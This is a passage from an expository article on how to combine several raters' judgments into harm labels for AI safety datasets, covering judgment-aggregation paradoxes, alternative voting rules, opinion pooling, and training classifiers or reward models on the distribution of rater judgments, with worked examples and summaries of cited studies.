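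The 2017 experiments tested a related preference. In one example, ten jurors consider whether there is evidence against a suspect. Six accept the argument that it was too dark for the witness to identify him, and four accept the opposing argument that the area was well lit. The group finds no evidence if it follows a plurality rule, but remains undecided if it follows the alternative rule of never contradicting any member. Awad and colleagues randomly varied whether the minority had four members or one, whether the decision would harm someone, and whether participants read that all members would have to defend the decision or share the blame for a mistake. Participants generally preferred the plurality rule, though not under every condition.

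Neither option in that experiment corresponds to voting on the criteria or to voting on the verdict. In the jurors' case, the six would have won both a vote on the arguments and a vote on the evidence. The preference for plurality does suggest that people accept outvoting a minority, but both procedures do that. A test for harm labels would need to show participants a panel for which the two procedures produce different labels, such as the original three raters, and ask which label they would accept. Some participants would need to be told that "unsafe" leads to a suspended account, and others that it leads to a change in a chatbot's training.

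## Other ways to reach one consistent label

A developer who is unhappy with both votes can use one of several procedures that take all the raters' answers, on the criteria and on the verdict, and always produce a consistent result. The impossibility theorems still apply, so each of these procedures breaks at least one of their conditions. Most give up independence, the condition that the group decides each proposition only from the votes on that proposition. Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, proposes a weaker condition, under which the group's judgment on a proposition may depend on the votes on any proposition relevant to it. The votes on "hateful" could then help to decide whether a reply is unsafe.

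The five raters' judgments of the reply about fasting can serve as a test case. Rater 1 flagged only hate, Rater 2 flagged hate and falsehood, Rater 3 flagged only danger, Rater 4 flagged only falsehood, and Rater 5 flagged nothing. "Hateful" and "false" therefore have two votes each, "dangerous" has one, and "unsafe" has four.

### The fewest disagreements

The Hamming distance between two judgment sets is the number of propositions on which they differ. Raters 1 and 3 differ on "hateful" and "dangerous", so their distance is 2. The distance-based rule chooses the consistent judgment set with the smallest total distance from all the raters' sets. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2018) lists several other names for this rule, including "median rule".

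The calculation needs only the vote totals. If the group calls the reply hateful and unsafe but neither dangerous nor false, it disagrees with three raters about hate, one about danger, two about falsehood and one about the verdict, for a total of seven disagreements.

| The group finds the reply | Total disagreements | Most with any one rater |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 9 | 3 |
| unsafe: hateful | 7 | 2 |
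| unsafe: dangerous | 9 | 3 |
| unsafe: false | 7 | 2 |
| unsafe: hateful and dangerous | 10 | 3 |
| unsafe: hateful and false | 8 | 3 |
| unsafe: dangerous and false | 10 | 3 |
| unsafe: all three | 11 | 4 |

Two sets tie, but both give the label "unsafe", so only the reason is undecided. In the original three-rater harm table, the tie affects the label too. "Safe", "unsafe: hateful" and "unsafe: dangerous" each have four disagreements, so the project needs a tie-breaking rule.

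Under "any criterion suffices", there is a shortcut. Let *n* be the number of raters, *U* the number who say "unsafe", and *M* the number who flag the most-flagged criterion. If the majority's answers contradict one another, the group can change its verdict to "safe", which adds 2*U* − *n* disagreements, or accept the most-flagged criterion, which adds *n* − 2*M*. Accepting the criterion is cheaper exactly when

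*U* + *M* > *n*.

The same test gives the correct label when there is no contradiction. Here 4 + 2 is more than 5, so the label is "unsafe". The rule is a compromise between conclusion-based aggregation, which requires only that *U* exceed half the panel, and premise-based aggregation, which requires that *M* does. With two criteria and ties counted as "unsafe", it is the compromise whose accuracy Alabert and Farré tested.

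The compromise depends on giving the verdict the same weight as one criterion. If a disagreement about the verdict counts *w* times as much as a disagreement about a criterion, the label is "unsafe" when *n* − 2*M* is less than *w*(2*U* − *n*). A very large *w* gives the conclusion-based label and a very small *w* gives the premise-based label, so the developer still has to decide how much the verdict matters.

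Endriss and colleagues proved that for arbitrary logical formulas, finding the closest consistent set is at least as hard as any problem in NP. This matters little for most harm labels, because the linking rule fixes the verdict once the criteria are settled. Twelve yes-or-no criteria therefore allow only 4,096 consistent sets. For 100,000 items, a program would compare about 410 million totals, which is manageable on an ordinary computer. Under "any criterion suffices", the shortcut needs only two counts per item.

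A small total number of disagreements can still leave one rater with many of them. In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) study a rule that minimizes the number of disagreements for the rater who disagrees most. For the fasting reply it picks the same two sets, as the table's last column shows. But it can overrule a nearly unanimous panel. Suppose 99 raters flag nothing and one flags both hate and danger. Choosing "safe" leaves that rater with three disagreements: hate, danger and the overall label. Choosing "unsafe" on just one criterion leaves no rater with more than two, so the rule chooses "unsafe".

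### Deciding the questions in order

A sequential rule takes the propositions one at a time. If earlier decisions settle a proposition, the group accepts what follows from them. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote. List (2002) calls this "priority to the past" in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*. The result is consistent because the group never accepts anything that conflicts with an earlier decision. However, the rule violates independence and favors propositions that come early.

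| Order of decisions | Last decision | Label |
|---|---|---|
| hateful, dangerous, false, unsafe | must be "safe" | safe |
| unsafe, hateful, dangerous, false | must be "false" | unsafe |
| unsafe, dangerous, false, hateful | must be "hateful" | unsafe |
| unsafe, hateful, false, dangerous | must be "dangerous" | unsafe |

Under the last order, the group calls the reply dangerous, although four of the five raters said it was not. Of the 24 possible orders, the six that put the verdict last give "safe". The other 18 give "unsafe", based on whichever criterion comes last.

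In List's example, three members of a government each want to spend more on two of three services, but each chooses a different pair. All three oppose a tax increase, and all agree that spending more on all three services would require one. If they vote on taxes first, they have to reject one of the spending increases, but if they vote on taxes last, they have to accept a tax increase.

List proved that deciding the questions in two different orders can give opposite answers exactly when the group's separate judgments contradict each other. The order therefore probably won't matter for most items in a dataset, but whoever sets it can choose the label for items with contradictory judgments. A fixed order is easiest to defend when some questions naturally come before others. For example, it makes sense to decide whether a post contains a threat before deciding whether the threat is credible.

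The votes can also set the order. Lang and colleagues describe a "ranked agenda" rule that considers judgments from most to least supported and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. For the fasting reply, "unsafe" and "not dangerous" come first with four votes each. "Not hateful" and "not false" then tie with three, and whichever the group accepts first excludes the other. This gives the same two possible results as the distance-based rule. Under "any criterion suffices", the two rules always agree if the criteria have no other links between them, because both resolve a contradiction by reversing the narrowest majority.

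The distance-based rule and the ranked agenda rule can differ when the links between propositions are more complicated. In an example by Lang and colleagues, 17 people judge five connected propositions. The group can restore consistency by reversing either one majority of 11 to 6 or two majorities of 10 to 7. The distance-based rule reverses the single majority because that adds five disagreements with individual judgments instead of six. The ranked agenda rule keeps the 11 to 6 majority because it has the most support of the three, and reverses the other two.

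### Adopting one rater's answers

A group can also adopt the complete judgment set of its most typical member. Endriss and Grandi (2014), in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters*, propose this as a substitute for the distance-based rule that takes less computation. The result is consistent because each rater's judgments are. The choice of rater depends on everyone's answers and can change from item to item, so the method is not an ordinary dictatorship. Like the distance-based rule, it violates independence.

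Their average-voter rule picks the rater who disagrees least, in total, with the other raters. In the example, Raters 1 and 4 tie with seven disagreements each, and both chose "unsafe", so that is the label. Their majority-voter rule picks the rater whose answers differ least from the majority's answer on each question. Raters 1, 3, 4 and 5 tie with one difference each, but they don't all give the same label, because Rater 5 chose "safe".

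Endriss and Grandi give a more extreme example with 23 voters and five yes-or-no questions. The majority-voter rule selects the answers of two people who said yes only to the first question, although the other 21 said no to it. The average-voter rule selects one of two sets of answers, each submitted by ten people. Each of these sets has 48 disagreements with the group's answers, compared with 65 for the majority-voter rule's choice.

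Both rules are quick to compute. Unless all raters agree, both produce fewer than twice as many disagreements as the distance-based rule. The average-voter rule also has an advantage when a developer merges two batches of raters. If the same judgment sets occur in both batches, any set that wins in both also wins in the merged panel. Under the majority-voter rule, a set that wins in both batches can lose after the merger.

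Another option is to adopt the complete set of judgments that the most raters submitted. Here, each of the five raters submitted a different set, so this method produces a five-way tie. The more criteria a project uses, the fewer raters are likely to match on all of them.

Developers may prefer to give reliable raters more weight without following any one of them completely. *Judgment Aggregation and Collective Annotation* (Endriss, 2016) reports a test in which crowdworkers judged whether one text followed from another, with ten judgments for each of 800 pairs. Simple plurality matched the expert labels on 85.6% of pairs. Weighting the crowdworkers by how often they agreed with the plurality raised this to 93.3%. Part of the gain may have come from breaking ties, which the comparison counted as errors. Weighting treats raters unequally, and it can still give contradictory answers to linked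 questions unless one rater outweighs all the others together.

### Letting a few raters decide

The rule "flag it if any rater flags it" decides each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone and, as shown earlier, is always consistent under "any criterion suffices". It is not neutral, because one rater is enough to establish a flag but all raters must agree to deny one. For the fasting reply, the group would accept all three criteria. The resulting set of judgments has 11 disagreements with the raters, the most of any consistent set.

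False alarms increase with every rater the developer adds. If each rater independently calls a harmless item unsafe with probability *a*, the chance that at least one of *n* raters does so is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The next table assumes that raters wrongly call 5% of harmless items unsafe and miss 40% of harmful ones.

| Raters | False alarms, any rater | False alarms, majority | Missed harm, any rater | Missed harm, majority |
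|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.7% | 6.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 43.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 24.7% |
| 21 | 65.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 17.4% |

A quota rule can require more than one flag but fewer than a majority. With a quota of two flags per criterion and the verdict derived from the results, the fasting reply is hateful, false and therefore unsafe. Suppose each of five raters wrongly flags each of three absent criteria 5% of the time. A quota of one would then mislabel 54% of harmless items, while a quota of two would mislabel 6.6%. The quota should grow with the panel, because with 20 raters a quota of two would mislabel 60% of harmless items.

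In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared any-vote with majority labels on the same judgments while testing a patch meant to strengthen safety in language models that further training had altered. Three other models judged each response, usually by deciding whether it refused a harmful request. The any-vote rule counted a response as a refusal if at least one judge did, so one vote was enough to label it safe rather than harmful. The table gives the average improvement in the safety score after the patch, in percentage points.

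| Models patched | Majority label | Any-vote label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8.5 | 26.6 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 3.5 | 23.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, 27 billion | 5.6 | 2.1 |

For the smallest models, the patch looked three to seven times as effective under any-vote labels as under majority labels. Han and Takahashi used majority labels for their main results because they considered the any-vote figures inflated. Across all the tests, the three judges gave the same label in only 22.4% of 275,966 cases. The comparison shows how much the choice of threshold can change a reported result, but it doesn't involve linked criteria or show which labels were more accurate.

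Accepting every flag can work well when judges find real faults but describe them differently. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used panels of models to look for faulty steps in written reasoning. With majority voting, 86% to 93% of the flagged steps were faulty, but the panels found only 38% to 63% of the faults because the judges seldom picked exactly the same step. Accepting every flag gave most of the benefit of having several judges.

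### Answers on a scale

Numerical answers can clash too, as the opening section showed with an example by Dietrich and List. Total output equals output per worker times the number of workers, and three experts gave these estimates:

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | Total output (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
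| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but neither the medians nor the averages do.

The same thing can happen with a severity scale. Suppose three raters score how likely a reply is to cause an injury and how severe the injury would be, each from 1 to 5. The risk is the product of the two scores, and a reply is unsafe if its risk is at least 9.

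| | Likelihood | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Rater B | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Multiplying the median likelihood by the median severity gives 4, so the reply is safe, but the median risk is 10, so it is unsafe. Averages reverse the labels, because the average scores multiply to 9 while the average risk is 8. Taking the highest score in each column, the graded version of "flag it if anyone does", is also inconsistent, since the highest scores multiply to 25 and the highest risk is 10. Taking the highest score would be consistent if the overall score were the worst of the category scores instead of a product.

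Dietrich and List proved that this problem arises whenever three or more linked answers can form a contradiction that disappears if any one of them is removed. No procedure can then meet six conditions at once. It must accept any answers from the raters, as long as each rater's own answers are consistent. It must produce a consistent result, treat raters alike, and decide each question only from the answers to that question. If the panel splits into two camps, each with its own complete set of answers, the procedure must favor neither set. The result must also stay the same if a rater switches to it. Averaging fails both this last condition and consistency. If half the raters answer 10 and half answer 20, the average is 15, but it rises if someone who answered 10 switches to 15.

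They also showed that a procedure can prevent manipulation only if it meets the last condition and treats each question separately. Preventing manipulation means that a rater can never move the group's answer to a question closer to their own by lying. Therefore, no procedure can prevent manipulation while meeting the other four conditions. The distance-based rule meets those four, so some raters will sometimes be able to gain by lying.

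Dietrich and List conclude that the median performs reasonably well even though it can give inconsistent results. Raters can't manipulate it, and a rater who types 50 instead of 5 barely changes it. The ratings only have to be ordered, so the median works for "mild", "moderate" and "severe", which have no meaningful average. It is also the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. If raters are independent, and each is more likely than not to avoid overestimating and more likely than not to avoid underestimating, the median approaches the truth as the panel grows. Contradictions then disappear, because the true values are consistent with each other. These assumptions are unrealistic, as are those of the jury theorem.

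When raters tend to score too low or too high, another quantile can be more accurate than the median. A project whose raters underestimate harm might use the 70th percentile of their scores.

Dietrich and List suggest two ways to keep the median and avoid contradictions. The first is to take medians of only the basic quantities and calculate the rest from them, which gives a risk of 4 in the example. This is premise-based aggregation for scores, so the result depends on which quantities count as basic. The second is to take the median on every question, which works only if, for any two raters, one scores at least as high as the other on every question. The medians are then all one rater's answers, as they are with yes-or-no raters who differ only in strictness. Raters A and B don't fit this pattern, because A scores higher on likelihood and B scores higher on severity.

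### Discussion before the vote

Discussion can settle disagreements, as it did in many cases for the two Bluesky annotators. If the raters come to agree on everything, this always removes any contradiction in their combined judgments, because each rater's own judgments are consistent, but partial agreement can create a contradiction.

Discussion can reduce disagreement among raters and still make their majority judgments inconsistent. Suppose five raters judge a reply under the rule "unsafe if hateful or dangerous". Raters 1 and 2 flag both criteria, Rater 3 flags only hate, and the others flag nothing. The majority consistently finds the reply hateful, not dangerous and unsafe. During a discussion, Rater 1 withdraws the hate flag and Rater 2 withdraws the danger flag. Disagreements between pairs of raters, counted across both criteria and the verdict, fall from 18 to 16. But "hateful" now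 has two votes, "dangerous" has one and "unsafe" still has three, so the majority judgments are inconsistent. If the label is derived from the votes on the criteria, it changes from "unsafe" to "safe", although no rater changed their verdict.

List's suggestion that discussion might leave raters differing only in strictness is still untested for harm labeling, because the recent evidence comes from panels of language models and addresses other questions. In *Reasoning Jury*, deliberation was more accurate than pooling the judges' flags in four of six panels and less accurate in the other two. Most of the improvement over a single judge came from having several independent judgments. Deliberation mainly merged duplicate complaints and settled conflicting ones, which could help when harm raters use different categories for the same fault.

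Discussion can also make raters' mistakes more alike. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) tested six models as safety reviewers. Without messages from peers, a majority vote produced fewer false alarms than the average reviewer. When the reviewers all saw the same message with the wrong label, the average reviewer's false-alarm rate rose to 87.5% and the majority's to 100%. Messages in favor of flagging influenced the reviewers much more than messages in favor of "safe". People may respond differently, and a single message is not a real discussion, but the result is a reason to collect each rater's answers before any discussion.

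An auditor with complete judgment sets from before and after a discussion could count the contradictions at both points. Less disagreement alone wouldn't show that there were fewer contradictions.

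## Training on the distribution of judgments

Any procedure that gives an item one label hides how many raters disagreed with that label. A developer can instead train on the distribution of judgments. If two of three raters call a reply unsafe, for example, its training target is "two thirds unsafe". Averages of consistent judgments can't contradict one another, so the paradox disappears from the training data. But this works only if the dataset records which answers came from the same rater.

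### Learning shares instead of labels

A classifier already outputs probabilities, so it can learn from rater shares without any change to its design. Let *pₖ* be the share of raters who gave answer *k*, and *qₖ* the probability that the model gives to it. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy,

*H*(*p*, *q*) = −(sum of all *pₖ* log *qₖ*).

With a hard label, one share is 1 and the others are 0, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty. If the shares are two thirds "unsafe" and one third "safe", the loss is lowest when the model gives "unsafe" a probability of two thirds. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, split the cross-entropy into two parts. One depends only on how much the raters disagree, so training can't change it. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are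 from the raters' shares and is zero only when they match.

A developer can get the same effect without computing any shares. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, consider a program that draws one rater's vote at random each time it trains on an item and uses that vote as a hard label. The loss is −log *qₖ* with probability *pₖ*, so its expected value is the cross-entropy above. The gradient depends on which vote is drawn, but the average gradient is the same as when training on the shares. The extra variation is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, which is zero for a unanimous item and 4/9 for a two-to-one split.

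A dataset that keeps each annotation as a separate row, as BeaverTails appears to, already contains the distribution of judgments to train on. Using all the rows trains the model to predict the share of raters who chose each label, although items with more annotations count for more.

A model can learn the distribution of judgments from even one randomly chosen rater per item. Suppose a dataset contains many similar replies, each of which 30% of the rater pool would call unsafe. If one rater judges each reply, about 30% of the labels will be "unsafe", and a model that can't distinguish the replies will learn a probability of 30%. If three raters judge each reply and the majority decides, only 21.6% of the labels will be "unsafe". With five raters, the figure falls to 16%. Larger panels make the majority label more stable, but here they also move the share of "unsafe" labels further from the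 share of raters who object.

### Models of individual raters

A distribution shows how many raters object to a reply but not which ones. A rater-level model predicts each rater's answer separately. In a common design, one shared network processes the text, and a separate output for each rater is trained on that rater's labels. Averaging the predictions gives a distribution.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of individual raters to let developers choose whose judgments count. The developer specifies a panel, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would judge a comment, and combines the predictions. It can also find the smallest change to the panel that would reverse the result.

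In their evaluation, 18 moderators of online communities designed panels to judge toxic comments. Compared with a large toxicity dataset, the panels had 2.9 times the representation of non-White raters and 31.5 times that of non-binary raters. Using these panels changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model of the combined ratings.

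The moderators' task had only one question. With several linked criteria, the software would have to predict each juror's answers to all of them together and apply the linking rule to each juror separately. If it instead took the panel's majority on each criterion, those majorities could contradict one another, as they can with real raters.

Researchers compare both kinds of model in a series of contests called Learning with Disagreements, or LeWiDi, which began in 2021. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second edition, which used only subjective tasks, such as detecting offensive language. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), the four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one text follows from another. Fifteen teams predicted the distribution of answers, each rater's answer, or both.

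The three systems that best predicted distributions first predicted each rater's answers and then combined the predictions. Individual answers were hard to predict when there were many raters. On the irony data, which had 506 raters, only the winning system did significantly better than always guessing the most common label, with an error rate of 28.9% compared with 31.6%. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest didn't test predictions for new raters.

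### Why averages can't contradict one another

The original three-rater harm table shows why averaging works. In the next table, 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", and an added column shows whether each rater finds the reply both hateful and dangerous.

| | Hateful | Dangerous | Both | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rater B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rater C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

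In each rater's row, the linking rule makes "unsafe" equal to "hateful" plus "dangerous" minus "both". Because this equation involves only addition and subtraction, it also holds for the averages: 1/3 + 1/3 − 0 = 2/3. A majority vote rounds each average to 0 or 1, which breaks the equation because "hateful" and "dangerous" round down while "unsafe" rounds up.

The argument works for any linking rule. A consistent judgment set is a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one permitted combination of answers. Averaging several such sets spreads the weight over several combinations, but combinations that the rule forbids still have zero weight. The average is therefore coherent, meaning that its probabilities obey the laws of probability and the linking rule.

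Averaging treats all raters and all propositions alike, and it computes each proposition's share of yes votes only from the votes on that proposition. It avoids List and Pettit's impossibility theorem by giving up the requirement that the group answer yes or no on every proposition. If someone later rounds each share separately to make a decision, the resulting answers can contradict each other again.

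### What the share for each criterion leaves out

Many datasets store one number per criterion, the share of raters who flagged it. Suppose three raters judge a reply under the rule "unsafe if hateful, dangerous or false", and each criterion gets one flag. One, two or all three raters could have judged the reply unsafe, and the shares would be the same.

| How the raters gave the three flags | Share for each criterion | Share saying "unsafe" |
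|---|---|---|
| One rater flagged all three | 1/3 | 33% |
| One rater flagged two, another flagged one | 1/3 | 67% |
| Each rater flagged a different criterion | 1/3 | 100% |

If each rater flagged a different criterion, the panel was unanimous that the reply is unsafe, but the stored shares don't show this. Treating the criteria as independent doesn't recover the verdict. The chance that none applies would then be 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%, which gives "unsafe" a share of about 70%, and no panel of three can produce that share.

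In general, the criterion shares only set limits on the share of raters who say "unsafe". That share is at least the largest criterion share, because everyone who flags that criterion says "unsafe". It is at most the sum of the criterion shares, capped at 100%, because the flags might all come from different people. In this example, it could be from 33% to 100%. If 5% of raters flag each of BeaverTails's 14 categories, it could be from 5% to 70%.

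Published data often gives a separate share for each label. In one LeWiDi-2025 dataset, raters can choose several labels per item, and the target for predicted distributions gives each label's share separately. The release also includes each person's answers, so a developer can recover which labels each person chose together. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), the soft labels give the share of raters who chose each emotion, and a hard label is 1 if any rater chose that emotion. Switching from this "flag it if anyone does" rule to shares also changes how much one person's flag counts.

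If each rater must choose exactly one label, the share of raters choosing each label gives the full distribution of judgments. This is the case in HateXplain, a dataset whose raters label social media posts "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". If three raters each choose a different label, two thirds of them find the post harmful, even though neither "hate speech" nor "offensive" has a majority.

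When the criteria can overlap, a dataset should store the joint distribution, which is the share of raters who gave each complete combination of answers. This takes little space because five raters can give at most five different combinations, so the project can keep one row of answers per rater.

With the joint distribution, a project can calculate how many raters would call the reply unsafe under a new rule requiring two criteria, or how many would flag a merged category such as "dangerous or false". It can't calculate either number from just the criterion shares and the share saying "unsafe", though those would be enough for a project that never changes its rule.

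The model can still lose information that the dataset preserves if it computes "unsafe" from the criteria as though they were independent, like the model described earlier. Suppose there are three criteria and each of three raters flagged a different one. The correct targets are then one third for each criterion and 100% for "unsafe", and the model can't match them all. If all four targets count equally, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 43% for each criterion and 82% for "unsafe".

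With two or three criteria, the model can have one output for every combination of answers, and the developer can get a verdict's probability by adding up the outputs for the combinations that produce it. With 14 criteria, giving the verdict its own output or predicting each rater's row is more practical. A developer can also draw one rater at random at each training step, but should use that rater's whole row, because drawing each criterion's answer from a different rater would bring back the assumption that the answers are independent.

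### The theory of opinion pooling

Averaging raters' judgments is a form of linear opinion pooling, which philosophers and statisticians studied long before anyone used it for AI training. In linear opinion pooling, the group's probability for each proposition is a weighted average of its members' probabilities, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Members can be unsure, and a rater who answers yes or no is the special case in which every probability is 1 or 0.

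*Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem showing that, on most agendas, linear pooling is the only method that meets two conditions. The first is independence, applied to probabilities instead of votes. The second is that if everyone's probabilities are compatible with being certain of something, the group's must be too. The theorem applies to agendas with more than four propositions that are neither always true nor always false, as long as those propositions don't all form a single chain of implications.

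The agenda with "hateful", "dangerous", "unsafe" and their negations meets these requirements. Ordered severity levels do form a chain, so they allow other methods. For instance, squaring the average shares for "severe", "at least moderate" and "at least mild" keeps them in the right order.

Linear pooling preserves unanimous probabilities, and it gives the same result whether the developer merges two categories before or after averaging. It stays coherent with unequal weights as long as each rater's weight is the same for every proposition. If the hate-speech expert and the doctor in the earlier example are each counted only on their own subject, both criteria get a probability of zero, but "unsafe" gets 100% whatever the weights, because both raters chose it.

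Linear pooling does not preserve independence between criteria. Suppose Rater A gives "hateful" and "dangerous" a probability of 90% each, Rater B gives them 10% each, and both raters consider the two criteria independent. Rater A then gives "both" a probability of 81%, and Rater B gives it 1%. Averaging the two raters with equal weights gives 50% for each criterion and 41% for "both", whereas independence would require 25% for "both".

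| | Hateful | Dangerous | Both | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 90% | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| Rater B | 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 41% | 59% |

The criteria are dependent in the averaged distribution, even when every rater thinks they are independent. Learning that the reply is hateful would make Rater A's view more credible, and Rater A also thinks the reply is dangerous. Multiplying the pooled shares as if the criteria were independent would therefore wrongly give 25% for "both" and 75% for "unsafe".

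The result of pooling raters' probabilities can also depend on whether they update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose a post gives someone's address, and the raters don't know whether the address is real. Rater A thinks there is an 80% chance that it is and, if so, a 90% chance that the post is dangerous. Rater B's figures are 20% and 30%. The raters then learn that the address is real. If each updates first, their probabilities of danger are 90% and 30%, which average 60%. If the developer pools first, the average probability of a real address is 50%, and the average probability that the address is real and the post is dangerous is (72% + 6%)/2, or 39%. Dividing 39% by 50% gives a 78% probability of danger. Pooling first gives Rater A more influence because that rater thought the address was more likely to be real.

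Gordienko and colleagues proved that the order makes no difference if everyone gave the evidence the same probability beforehand. In their example, three people each think it is 70% likely that population aging is straining health care and pensions. When they learn that it is, the group's probability that the country needs new immigration policies to attract skilled workers becomes 67% in either order.

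A similar problem arises with stored yes-or-no answers. Suppose a reviewer establishes that the reply in the original harm table is hateful. A program that updates the joint distribution on this fact will drop Raters B and C, who said it wasn't, leaving only Rater A. The share calling the reply dangerous will then fall from one third to zero. But if Rater B would accept the correction and still find the reply dangerous, the share should stay at one third. Asking the raters again is safer than treating their shares as one person's beliefs.

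### Experiments on hate and sexism

Two studies of abusive language compared three ways of training a model: on the majority label, on the share of raters who chose each label, and with a separate output for each rater. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and the researchers trained two Arabic language models in each of the three ways. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) compared the same methods using one English model and HateXplain, which has 20,148 posts with three raters each.

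| | Majority labels | Rater shares | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sexism:** macro-F1 (higher is better) | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.755 |
| **Sexism:** distance from rater shares (lower is better) | 0.508 | 0.486 | 0.470 |
| **Hate:** accuracy on all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| **Hate:** accuracy where raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| **Hate:** accuracy where raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

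Macro-F1 measures agreement with the majority label and weights the sexist and non-sexist classes equally. The distance is twice the gap between the predicted and actual share of raters who said "sexist". None of the differences in macro-F1 was statistically significant. Only five of the 16 differences in distance were significant, and one of those was an increase.

The sexism averages combine two opposite effects. Training on shares usually brought predictions closer to the raters on comments that divided them, but moved predictions further from the raters on unanimous comments. Both changes would occur if the model simply became less certain about every comment. To check whether the models could identify contested comments, Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how often each one ranked a contested comment above a unanimous one. The best model trained on Arabic text did so 67% of the time and a simple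 word-based classifier up to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

On HateXplain, training on shares produced no significant gain in any group of disputed posts. The rater-level model did worst on these posts, with only 24.5% accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts, compared with 45.4% for the majority-label model, but it was less confident when wrong. On posts where the raters disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive, average confidence when wrong was 71% for the majority-label model, 65% for the model trained on shares, and 50% for the rater-level model. Muhumuza and colleagues averaged all 106 rater outputs to get each prediction, which they note can lose minority views that the separate outputs have learned.

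A model's ranking depends heavily on the metric. A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split gets no extra credit when the test records only the majority answer. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a 2023 contest on detecting sexism in tweets, in which the top team on majority labels placed 14th to 16th when the organizers scored predictions against the distribution of raters' labels.

Training on the distribution of judgments has worked better on some other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on three datasets, repeating the training ten times for each kind of label.

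| Dataset | Raters per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, rater shares | Reduction in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one text follows from another | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 13% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 16% |
| Hard-to-classify images | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 32% |

Only the first gain in accuracy was significant, but the improvement in KL divergence was significant on all three. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but in their figures the reduction is 32% only for the images and averages about 20%.

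Training on shares seems to help more when the items are more ambiguous. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), training on shares instead of new majority labels raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points on a dataset of ambiguous images, with smaller gains on clearer images. In the emotion study, hard labels gave the best macro-F1, 0.616, while shares gave probabilities closer to the raters'.

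None of these experiments compared a joint distribution with separate criterion shares. The calculations above prove that separate shares lose information, but nobody has measured how much that loss worsens a trained harm classifier.

### Rater disagreement in alignment training

The largest reported benefit comes from language-model alignment. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses on gender-related topics. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on five-point scales. Raters of the same response gave different scores about 85% of the time.

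In one study, researchers trained seven language models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on several versions of the same toxicity ratings. One version kept every rating. Others used the majority rating, the rounded average, one rater's answer, or only the responses on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and using a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than using yes-or-no answers did.

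Part of the 53% may come from having more data. Raters gave 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, so keeping them all gave the models about three times as many ratings to learn from. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of training examples. The experiment also used one criterion at a time, although the raters' answers show why combinations of criteria matter. When raters judged a response emotionally aware, they also judged it toxic 20.8% of the time.

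Preference data raise a further problem, because a standard reward model gives each response a single score. The modeled probability that people prefer response A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores. A 60–40 split among raters corresponds to a difference of 0.41, and a 90–10 split to 2.20. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that this method represents disagreement as a smaller difference, so the model can't distinguish a pair that divides people sharply from one whose responses everyone finds about equally good. The paper proposes predicting the spread of each response's reward as well as its average.

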